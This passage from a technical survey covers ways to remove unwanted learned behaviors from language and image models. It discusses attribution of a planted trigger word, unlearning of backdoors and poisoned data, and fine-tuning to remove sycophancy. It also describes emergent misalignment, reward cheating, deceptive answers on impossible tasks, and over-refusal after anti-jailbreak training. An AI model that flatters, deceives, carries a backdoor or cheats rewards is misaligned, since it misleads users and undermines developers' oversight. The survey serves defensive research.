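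The attribution methods compared the gradient of each training step with the gradient for producing "QZXBT". They identified the boosted responses four to five times as accurately as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, using no information about the behavior, did nearly as well, and it matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs.

This follows from how the advantage is calculated. If all four responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The bonus made rewards within a group differ, so steps that contained boosted responses tended to have larger gradients. The attribution methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning. Among those steps, they did no better than chance, partly because each step had a single gradient for all its responses.

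Nautiyal therefore also computed gradients for individual responses newly generated from a saved checkpoint. Fluency confounded the results, because by then most of the model's natural-sounding responses contained "QZXBT". After a correction for fluency, the results still varied between runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. Generating a new batch of responses from the second model lowered its direction score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance.

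Comparing only the gradient of the trigger word gave more consistent results. That gradient pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, as long as the target came from real responses containing the word. This narrower comparison may help with behaviors that occur in a few identifiable words, but it is less likely to help with flattery, which can run through a whole response.

The experiment tested only one small model and one planted word, so it cannot establish what happens in reinforcement learning generally. But it was an easy case, in which a text search combined with the rewards would have found nearly all the relevant responses. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins in much the same way.

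### Telling the two kinds of cause apart early

A developer can often learn whether filtering is likely to work before paying for a full search. Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than any of the attribution methods, so it makes sense to start with checks that need no retraining:

1. **Test the previous checkpoint.** Start its answers the way an assistant would, or have it continue responses from the finished model that stop just before the behavior. If it shows the behavior, search the data from earlier stages first.
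2. **Test the models that wrote the data.** If the model behind the preferred responses shows the behavior much more often than the model behind the rejected ones, the whole dataset may be teaching it.
3. **Train on random subsets and on an unrelated slice.** A behavior that survives in a small random subset, or appears after training on code alone, probably doesn't depend on a few documents. One that disappears may.
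4. **Compare targeted with random removal.** Delete equal amounts, repeat each run with several random seeds, and check that the retrained models still work as assistants. Run the same ranking on a mixture with a known bad part to make sure that it can find something.
5. **Train on the suspects.** Add the highest-ranked examples to data that does not produce the behavior. This restored refusal in Olmo 3. Kowal and colleagues got a stronger effect from the highest-ranked tenth or fifth of an insecure-code mixture than from all of it. For Olmo 3's sycophancy, the highest-ranked pairs did little more than random ones.
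6. **Replace the suspects' responses.** Have a model without the behavior answer the same prompts. If this works where deletion failed, the developer has found a usable remedy even though the cause is not concentrated.

The random-subset test can be misleading when a concentrated cause contains many redundant examples. If the training data contained 500 of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, a random half of the data would still plant the backdoor, but a random tenth probably would not. Testing several subset sizes helps but doesn't settle every case. When a whole dataset consists of bad advice, as in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, even a random 5% can produce the full effect, and the right response is to remove the dataset.

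Searching the data for a hidden trait may eventually become another option. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt expressing the trait that a dataset conveys. In one test, the researchers used logit-linear selection to choose 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to transmit sycophancy or misalignment, and SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the chosen trait. Because the researchers selected those pairs deliberately, the test does not show that SALVE would find a trait that had spread through a dataset by accident.

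For reinforcement learning, Nautiyal recommends comparing every attribution score with gradient size and fluency, and repeating the analysis on new training runs and new batches of responses. Small LoRA runs need a similar check because the amount of hidden transfer depends on the rank and the quantity of data. A developer should repeat at least one important comparison with full fine-tuning or a much larger sample before abandoning the search.

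## Unlearning from an incomplete or substitute set of examples

Removing, replacing or rewriting training data corrects a model only after another training run. Unlearning changes the already trained model, using whatever bad examples the developer has found. Researchers designed most unlearning algorithms for privacy requests, in which somebody identifies every record to delete. A developer with a poisoned model rarely has all the bad examples and may have none.

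### When the developer has found only part of the bad data

The formal definition of corrective unlearning comes from Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. As before, $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every bad training example, and the forget set $S$ contains the ones the developer has found. The share found is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S|}{|S^{\text{full}}|}$$

The algorithm receives the trained model, all the training data and $S$, but no information about which other examples are bad. Goel and colleagues assume that $S$ is a random sample of $S^{\text{full}}$, as it would be if a developer carefully checked a random portion of the data.

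They measure two things. If $X_m$ contains the inputs that the manipulation affects, such as every image with the trigger in it, and $y$ is the correct answer for input $x$, then a corrected model $M$ has

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = \Pr[M(x)=y \mid x \in X_m], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{retain}} = \Pr[M(x)=y \mid x \notin X_m]$$

A good algorithm raises corrected accuracy even when $\alpha$ is small, and it leaves retained accuracy unchanged. Stopping the attack is not enough, because a model that answers at random whenever the trigger appears still has low corrected accuracy.

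Retraining without the known bad examples $S$ leaves the undiscovered ones in the data. Goel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures. They whitened a few pixels in the corner of 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave all 500 the same label. When fewer than 80% of the poisoned images were known, retraining without the known ones did not weaken the backdoor. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on the remaining data also worked poorly.

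In another experiment, half of the cat and dog images had swapped labels. Retraining helped steadily more as more of the wrong labels were identified. A backdoor is harder to weaken gradually because a few leftover images can teach the model the whole rule, that a white corner means a certain label, and the model then applies it to images it has never seen.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

One method did remove the backdoor from a small sample of the poisoned images. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), developed by Foster and colleagues, shrinks the weights that matter unusually much to the forget set:

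1. For each weight $\theta_i$, estimate how sensitive the loss on the forget set is to that weight. Do the same for the rest of the training data.
2. Divide the first sensitivity by the second to get the weight's relative importance, $r_i$.
3. Wherever $r_i$ exceeds a chosen threshold, replace $\theta_i$ with $\lambda\theta_i / r_i$, where $\lambda$ controls the strength of the correction.
4. Leave all the other weights as they are.

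With $\lambda = 1$, SSD shrinks a weight that matters 800 times as much to the forget set as to everything else to 1/800 of its value. SSD never trains on the remaining data, so any poisoned examples left in it cannot reintroduce the backdoor.

With 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified, SSD restored the model's accuracy on triggered images. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories. SSD also removed a backdoor from a classifier of medical scans, but it did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs.

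Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. The importance ratios supported this. Some weights in the backdoored model had ratios of around 800, while none in the confused model reached 200. If a broad disposition such as sycophancy is also spread over many weights, SSD would probably fail on it too.

The method's settings are also hard to choose, because measuring corrected accuracy requires correct labels that the developer may not have. Goel and colleagues instead averaged the model's overall accuracy with the share of forget-set images whose predicted label changed.

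### Later methods for images and graphs

A successor to SSD gradually increases the number of weights it alters and stops once the model no longer gives the forget set its planted labels. Schoepf and Foster (2024) report in *Potion* that this reduced the average loss of accuracy from SSD's 5.68% to 1.41%.

Potion still relies on the corruption being concentrated in a few weights. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared methods along two dimensions, the share of bad data found and how much the bad examples have in common, which it calls regularity. Examples that share a trigger are highly regular, unlike randomly mislabeled ones. Earlier methods worked in one part of this space and failed elsewhere.

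REM is meant to work in all of it. It uses negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method from language models that resembles DPO without the better response. For a prompt $x$ and an unwanted response $y$, NPO minimizes

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities from the original model and the one in training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. The loss falls as $y$ becomes less likely than it was originally. The pressure then fades, which helps prevent the collapse that can follow from simply training a model to get the forget set wrong.

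REM adapts NPO to image classifiers in four steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. **Remove.** Apply NPO to the original neurons, using only the forget set. This weakens the corruption but also harms the model's general performance.
3. **Repair and redirect.** Train on all the data to restore performance. Every known bad example passes through the same group of new neurons, while other examples use random groups. NPO continues on the original neurons, so the corruption collects in the new ones.
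4. **Drop.** Delete the new neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in three ways and varied the share identified from 10% to 100%. On average, the model correctly classified 81% of the corrupted images after REM, compared with 54% after retraining without the identified images and 35% with no correction. Accuracy on clean test images was about 90% with REM, with retraining and with no correction. However, step 3 needs the whole training set, so REM cannot help someone who has only the model's weights.

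*A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents Cognac, an unlearning method for graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as the members of a social network. Bad data is especially damaging to these models because its effects spread along the connections. With only 5% of the manipulated data identified, Cognac recovered most of the performance of a model trained on fully corrected data and did better than retraining without the identified data.

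The results for SSD, Potion and REM come from image classifiers and Cognac's come from graph networks, so none of them involved a language model. Such successes are also unusual, since *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when less than 80% of the bad data is known.

### Incomplete forget sets in language models

Making a language model unlearn some facts about a person does little to remove the others. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about fictitious authors. For each of 20 authors, they put five of the learned facts in the forget set and left five out. They then used gradient ascent to raise the model's loss on the forget set.

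Before unlearning, the model gave the correct answers an average probability above 0.99. Afterward, the average was 0.31 for facts in the forget set, 0.62 for the omitted facts about the same authors, and 0.66 for facts about other authors that the model was supposed to keep. The probability of the omitted facts therefore fell mostly because unlearning damaged the model in general.

Comparing gradients, as TracIn does, explains this. A step of gradient ascent on the forget set makes the model worse at other examples only to the extent that their gradients align with the forget set's. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients for different facts about one author were no more alike than those for unrelated facts. Documents that share a backdoor trigger should have more similar gradients, which would make partial unlearning more effective. The experiment did not include any such documents.

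When the forget set also included five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.41, compared with 0.66 without those facts. The algorithm had nothing to remove, so it changed weights that the model used for other things. Assembling a forget set by guesswork risks the same damage. Kim and colleagues instead question the model repeatedly to find out which facts it has learned, then build the forget set from its answers. For an unwanted behavior, the equivalent would be to use bad responses that the model has produced.

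Small forget sets work much better for whole subjects. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a small part of the usual forget set, even one chosen at random, is enough to unlearn on two standard benchmarks. It attributes this to a few important keywords that account for most of the effect. Those keywords recur throughout a text on a subject like virology, while separate facts about an invented author have little in common. Similarly, in image models, a sample of the bad data was most useful when the bad examples resembled one another.

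### Building a substitute forget set

A developer who can't find any of the original bad examples can write or collect similar ones. The exact wording does not seem to matter much. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model using RMU, which pushes the model's activations on the forget set toward a random vector while keeping its activations on other text unchanged. Accuracy on a test of the hazardous knowledge fell from 64% to 32% with the original documents and to 31% with rewritten versions. Hiding 30% of the words also made little difference, though unlearning weakened when they hid more.

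For backdoors with a known trigger, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need no training data at all:

1. Put the trigger on some new images and give them the attacker's label.
2. Fine-tune the backdoored model on these images, which makes the backdoor stronger.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the direction of the change.
4. Move the original weights in the opposite direction, just far enough that the attack works on at most 1% of the new images.

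This method averaged 90.3 out of 100 on a score that combines accuracy with resistance to the attack, compared with 94.5 for a model trained on clean data and 54.5 for Potion. Fine-tuning on clean images scored zero because the backdoor survived it. The models tested were again image classifiers, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't carry out the method's first step.

### Searching the corpus for what to forget

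*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduced CLEANSLATE, a benchmark for constructing forget sets. The task is to stop a language model from reproducing certain songs or books without affecting others. The benchmark contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books. A model counts as able to reproduce a passage if, given 100 characters of the work, it assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters.

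Finding copies of the lyrics in the training data may not solve this, because pieces of a well-known song turn up in many unrelated documents. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review that describes a sandwich. In one corpus, they overlapped with at least 147 documents. Some of a song's words may also be older than the song, as in "Red Terror" by The Weeknd, which quotes a poem from 1910.

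For each of six models, Jha and colleagues selected 50 works to suppress and searched a training corpus for matching text. They built forget sets from the best matches and unlearned them with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. When they used keyword search on pretraining data, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by an average of 21.4% for the works to be suppressed and 23.4% for the works meant to be kept. Two other search methods gave similar results. The effect varied widely by model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 29% of the passages to be suppressed and 51% of the others, while Olmo 3 7B barely changed. Only Olmo 3 32B consistently lost more of the passages to be suppressed than of the others.

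The researchers then skipped the search and put the test passages in the forget set. This suppressed 99.4% of the requested passages, but also 86.3% of the passages the model was meant to keep. Average scores on six tests of general ability fell by 5.5 percentage points. So even a forget set containing exactly the target text did not produce selective unlearning.

They also gave the same forget sets to two other algorithms, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. The averages for the three models they tested this way were:

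| Forget set | Algorithm | Requested passages suppressed (%) | Other passages suppressed (%) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

UNDIAL suppressed nearly all the requested passages when it used the search results, so those results had some use. But no combination was selective. With the test passages, UNDIAL left general ability intact but suppressed 84% of the passages the models were meant to keep. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks would have missed this damage.

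CLEANSLATE tests verbatim text, and flattery has no fixed passage to suppress, so these percentages do not predict how well developers could remove sycophancy. The difficulty of searching probably applies to sycophancy too, because a search for sycophantic documents returns text that resembles the behavior, whether or not that text caused it. Developers should also test forget sets and algorithms together, and measure the good behaviors closest to the bad one, such as agreeing with users who are right and comforting users who are upset. Dispositions are easier to work with than verbatim text in one respect, because a developer can generate as many flattering responses as needed.

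### Choosing examples by how distinctive they are

Some examples of an unwanted behavior are easier to separate from acceptable text than others. Distributional unlearning, introduced in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025), makes use of this. It treats the unwanted and wanted text as two probability distributions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and looks for an edited distribution $p$ that satisfies

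$$\text{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon$$

KL divergence measures how poorly the second distribution accounts for samples from the first. The edited data should be at least $\alpha$ away from the unwanted text and within $\varepsilon$ of the wanted text.

Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, proved that, for a fixed number of deletions, the best examples to delete are those with the highest ratio $p_1(x)/p_2(x)$, where $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ are the probabilities of example $x$ in the unwanted and acceptable text. For example, an insult that is 50 times as common in toxic text as in acceptable text should be deleted before a mild swear word that is only twice as common. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier on a language model's embeddings to distinguish the two kinds of text. On toxic comments and newsgroup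 posts, their method removed more of the unwanted text's influence than other selection methods for the same harm to the rest.

The ranking can reduce the number of examples that an unlearning algorithm needs. But as Paulo and colleagues found with a harmfulness classifier, an example's appearance is a poor guide to how much it changed the model. When the cause is spread across many examples, deleting the most distinctive ones may fail for the same reason that other filters did.

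### Why behavior needs a different objective from knowledge

Making a model fail on the forget set can be an acceptable way to remove dangerous knowledge. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model unlearned with RMU responds to a passage about viral vectors with a string of symbols and blank lines. The same result would be useless for sycophancy, because a user who asks for feedback on a business plan still needs an answer. *RESTOR* (2024) raises a similar problem by testing whether unlearning restores knowledge that bad documents have corrupted. Schoepf and colleagues note that standard methods may fail to restore the correct facts.

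A model that no longer shows a behavior should still understand it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes a way of responding from knowledge about it, so a corrected model could explain flattery, or write a flattering character in a play, without flattering the user. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) points out that a deceptive model's knowledge is intact and only its report is wrong. Removing that knowledge would leave the model unable to tell the truth.

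There is some experimental evidence that the two tasks need different objectives. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, worked with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they reused an objective designed for dangerous knowledge, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then trained a probe for toxicity at each of several layers and minimized

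$$\sum_{i}\,(h_i \cdot w_i)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the model's activation at layer $i$ on the last token of a toxic text and $w_i$ is that layer's probe. This removes the part of the activation that indicates toxicity and leaves the rest free. With a second term that preserved activations on ordinary text, it reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

The intervention covered nine layers because the toxicity direction varied considerably between layers. The improvement is modest. Toxic language is easier to recognize than most dispositions, and the experiment doesn't show that this objective would work on sycophancy.

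To remove sycophancy, a developer can pair each flattering response with an impartial response to the same prompt. *RepSelect* (2026) does this for 250 prompts, using the flattering responses as the forget set and the impartial ones as examples of what to keep. The two sets differ only in the behavior, so unlearning is less likely to damage the model's ability to answer. *RapidUn* (2025) similarly pairs each poisoned answer with a clean one to remove backdoors from language models.

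Unlearning can remove at least some planted behaviors from ordinary test responses. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) applied NPO to three versions of Qwen3.5-9B, using 1,000 examples of an unwanted behavior for each. After 50 updates, followed by fine-tuning aimed at a different behavior, none of 100 test responses from each model showed the unlearned behavior. However, a behavior that occurs in up to about 3% of responses could still be absent from a sample of 100. The behavior might also return, since unlearned knowledge often does after fine-tuning on a few examples.

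## Fine-tuning a visible behavior away

Some unwanted behaviors are easy to elicit. For example, a sycophantic model will back down from a correct answer when a user says the answer is wrong. A developer who can reliably elicit a behavior can write examples of what the model should have done instead, without knowing which training data caused the problem.

In rough order of effort, the developer can return to an earlier version, fine-tune the model on good responses, train it on pairs of good and bad responses, or run reinforcement learning with a penalty for the behavior.

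### Returning to an earlier version

A rollback replaces the model with a saved version that lacks the behavior. It requires no training, so it is the fastest complete remedy when such a version exists. OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, as a quick partial fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

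The rollback also undid any improvements the update had made. OpenAI had combined several changes in one model, including some meant to make better use of memory and more recent data, so it could not roll back the flattery alone.

Somebody also has to notice the behavior, and OpenAI's checks before release had missed the model's sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. The trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to earn. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and released the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch.

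Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version behaves better. OLMo 2's SFT version refused the harmful requests that its DPO version answered, so a rollback would have worked there, though it would also have removed everything else the model learned from DPO. A rollback would help much less with the models that Yang and colleagues studied, which were already sycophantic after SFT. Going back to before SFT would leave the developer without a usable assistant.

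OpenAI treated its rollback as a first step. In its initial statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change its training methods and system prompts.

### Supervised fine-tuning on counterexamples

Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts that elicit the behavior and a good response to each. In an early example, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a fictional professor agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. The target response gave the correct answer either way, so a model could not do well by following the professor.

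This works only if the model can already classify the claim correctly as true or false. If it can't, the correct answers look random, and it may learn to answer at random. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims without the professor's opinion and removed the claims it got wrong. A 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without this filter and almost perfectly with it.

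Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model (8 billion parameters) and six hours on 512 chips for the largest (540 billion). Afterward, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. The larger models also stopped agreeing with absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user endorsed them, although the new examples contained no arithmetic. The smallest model instead began agreeing with every false sum.

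Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights unrelated to the behavior. In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed supervised pinpoint tuning, which updates only the attention heads responsible for sycophancy. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. *MONICA* (2025) groups this method with Wei and colleagues' because both build a targeted dataset and update the model's weights. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) narrows the target further by breaking the model's activations into interpretable features and fine-tuning only those related to sycophancy.

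Good responses can also become outdated. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore users' wrong suggestions, using responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model. After this training, Gemini followed wrong suggestions more often, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

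They avoided this problem by having the model supply its own good responses:

1. Ask the model a question without any opinion from the user, and record its answer.
2. Add a sentence in which the user favors a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the altered question.

A variant of this consistency training works on activations instead of words. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{opinion}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

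where $h$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, and $p_{\text{opinion}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ are the prompts with and without the user's opinion. The comparison covers only the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share.

Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, using the answer to the clean question as the better response and the answer to the altered question as the worse one. They then measured how often each model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer:

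| Training | Gemma 2 2B (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48.9 | 67.8 | 86.0 |
| SFT on an older model's responses | 61.8 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| DPO | 72.0 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Consistency of words | 61.7 | 79.5 | 89.2 |
| Consistency of activations | 64.0 | 80.1 | 86.7 |

Consistency training improved all three models with little or no loss on MMLU. The activation method did somewhat worse when the researchers restricted it to the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers. A method that updates only a few components could likewise miss part of the behavior.

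Consistency training requires a version of each prompt on which the model already behaves well, so it suits a model that changes its answer when the user states an opinion. It would do little for a model that praises every business plan, because no single sentence in the prompt causes the praise.

### Preference pairs

Preference training needs a good and a bad response for every prompt. The bad responses are usually easy to collect when the behavior is easy to elicit, and the developer can train directly against them. However, the results are less predictable. DPO was the best of Irpan and colleagues' methods on the smallest model but the worst on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it made the model much more sycophantic.

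The two responses in a preference pair should differ in little except the unwanted behavior. Otherwise, the model may learn something else from them, as Olmo 3 learned sycophancy from ordinary preference pairs. A developer can reduce this risk by having the same model write both responses, as Irpan and colleagues did.

The pairs must also show the kind of sycophancy being removed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* cites evidence that agreement and flattery correspond to independent directions in a model's activations. Training a model to defend its correct answers may therefore leave its tendency to praise bad poetry unchanged.

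### When the model stops accepting corrections

A model that never changes its answer would pass any test of whether it gives in to pressure, but it would frustrate users who are right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note with real evidence.

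They built DPO pairs that taught models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two rates changed as follows, in percentage points, on a fact-checking dataset and a mathematics dataset:

| Pairs used | Caves to pressure, facts | Accepts evidence, facts | Caves to pressure, math | Accepts evidence, math |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −25.9 | −18.3 |
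| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +11.7 | +15.0 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On factual questions, training the model to resist pressure lowered its rate of accepting evidence more than it raised its rate of resisting pressure. But on questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training improved both rates.

Training to resist pressure reduced caving in 12 of 16 cases across four models and four datasets, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model worse at accepting evidence. Training on both kinds of pairs helped, but still failed to improve both behaviors in seven of the 16 cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the good responses alone showed the same trade-off.

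All four cases in which training failed to reduce caving involved Qwen3-8B, which had caved least before training, at 17.1% on average. Training made it cave more on every dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the least sycophantic model in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, and DPO made it more sycophantic. Two examples don't establish a rule, but a developer whose model rarely shows a behavior should check that training against the behavior doesn't increase it.

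Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive caving and justified correction, so training against one may weaken the other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that reply length also matters. When a model cannot finish its reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. When it can finish, the two are no longer linked in this way, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Tests that force short answers may therefore exaggerate both the trade-off and the harm from pushback.

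Other corrections can go too far in similar ways. Tülu 3's training examples for rejecting false claims led it to deny true statements about inventors. Irpan and colleagues used consistency training to make Gemini 2.5 Flash resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The success rate of one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but on one test of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding examples of such requests with helpful answers would reduce the damage. For sycophancy, the equivalent is to add examples in which the user is right.

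### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to write good responses, but does need a reliable way to score bad ones. A simple version subtracts a penalty from the usual reward:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ is a judge's score for the unwanted behavior, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too small, flattery can still increase the total reward. If it is too large, the model may learn to contradict everyone as the safest way to earn reward. The model can also exploit any flaw in the judge.

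OpenAI used a reward of this general kind for GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

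These are the strongest results from a widely used product, and they are more convincing than a benchmark alone because they include measurements on real traffic. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The sycophancy scores also don't measure whether the model became worse at accepting valid corrections.

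OpenAI also gave GPT-5's reasoning model impossible tasks, such as ones that needed a broken tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. On a test with broken browsing tools, the model responded deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier o3 model. This method requires the developer to build situations in which the model would otherwise lie, which is much more work than writing a list of prompts.

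A probe can replace the judge. *A Few Bad Neurons* describes how Papadatos and Freedman trained one to detect sycophancy in the activations of a reward model, which predicts human approval, and used the probe's output to adjust the reward. For each prompt, they generated several responses and kept the one with the highest adjusted reward. This reduced sycophancy in the responses selected from several open models, but it did not change the models' weights.

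Later changes to training can also weaken the penalty. OpenAI believes a new reward weakened an older one in GPT-4o, so a developer should repeat the sycophancy tests whenever the mixture of rewards changes.

### Restoring an emergently misaligned model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of training on one subject could be enough to correct emergent misalignment, even though it affects a model's answers on many subjects.

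OpenAI researchers first made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on either secure code or accurate health advice for 35 steps, using four examples per step. After training on secure code, 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous answer. Health advice worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned.

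Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, including malicious ones, and that training on the insecure code made it more likely to imitate the malicious ones. They found a feature in its activations, associated with the speech of morally questionable characters, that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. If imitating a few such characters causes most of the misbehavior, a small change that makes the model imitate them less could correct its answers on many subjects at once.

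The model trained on the health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on the secure code, so Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another subject mainly suppress the broader misbehavior. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The researchers also caution that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

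In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when test questions resemble the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with helpful, honest answers. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the usual rate. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

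Most developers would consider a repair with so small a remainder a success. The context mattered far more when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in one dataset instead of training on the good ones afterward. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the coding prompt raised this to 22.3%. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

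Realistic safety training can also leave a large difference in behavior between contexts. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

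### Ordinary inputs and inputs that elicit the behavior

An experiment on political sycophancy compared these two kinds of corrective training. Researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative users. They treated the conservative answers as the unwanted behavior, then repeated some tests with the sides swapped. In a real case, a model might behave well when it seems to be talking to its developer and badly with everyone else.

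The researchers then trained the model to give liberal answers to different groups of users. Before this training, it almost always gave conservative answers to clearly conservative users. Afterward, it gave them liberal answers at these rates:

| Users in the corrective examples | Number of examples | Liberal answers to clearly conservative users (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clearly conservative | 16 | 76 |
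| Gun owners of uncertain politics | 16 | 85 |
| Gun owners of uncertain politics | 800 | 99 |
| Clearly liberal | 2,400 | about 88 |

The result from training on gun owners' profiles is the most encouraging, because a developer rarely knows exactly which users or situations bring out a behavior. Many of these profiles could have described liberals, but training on them still corrected the model's answers to users who were obviously conservative.

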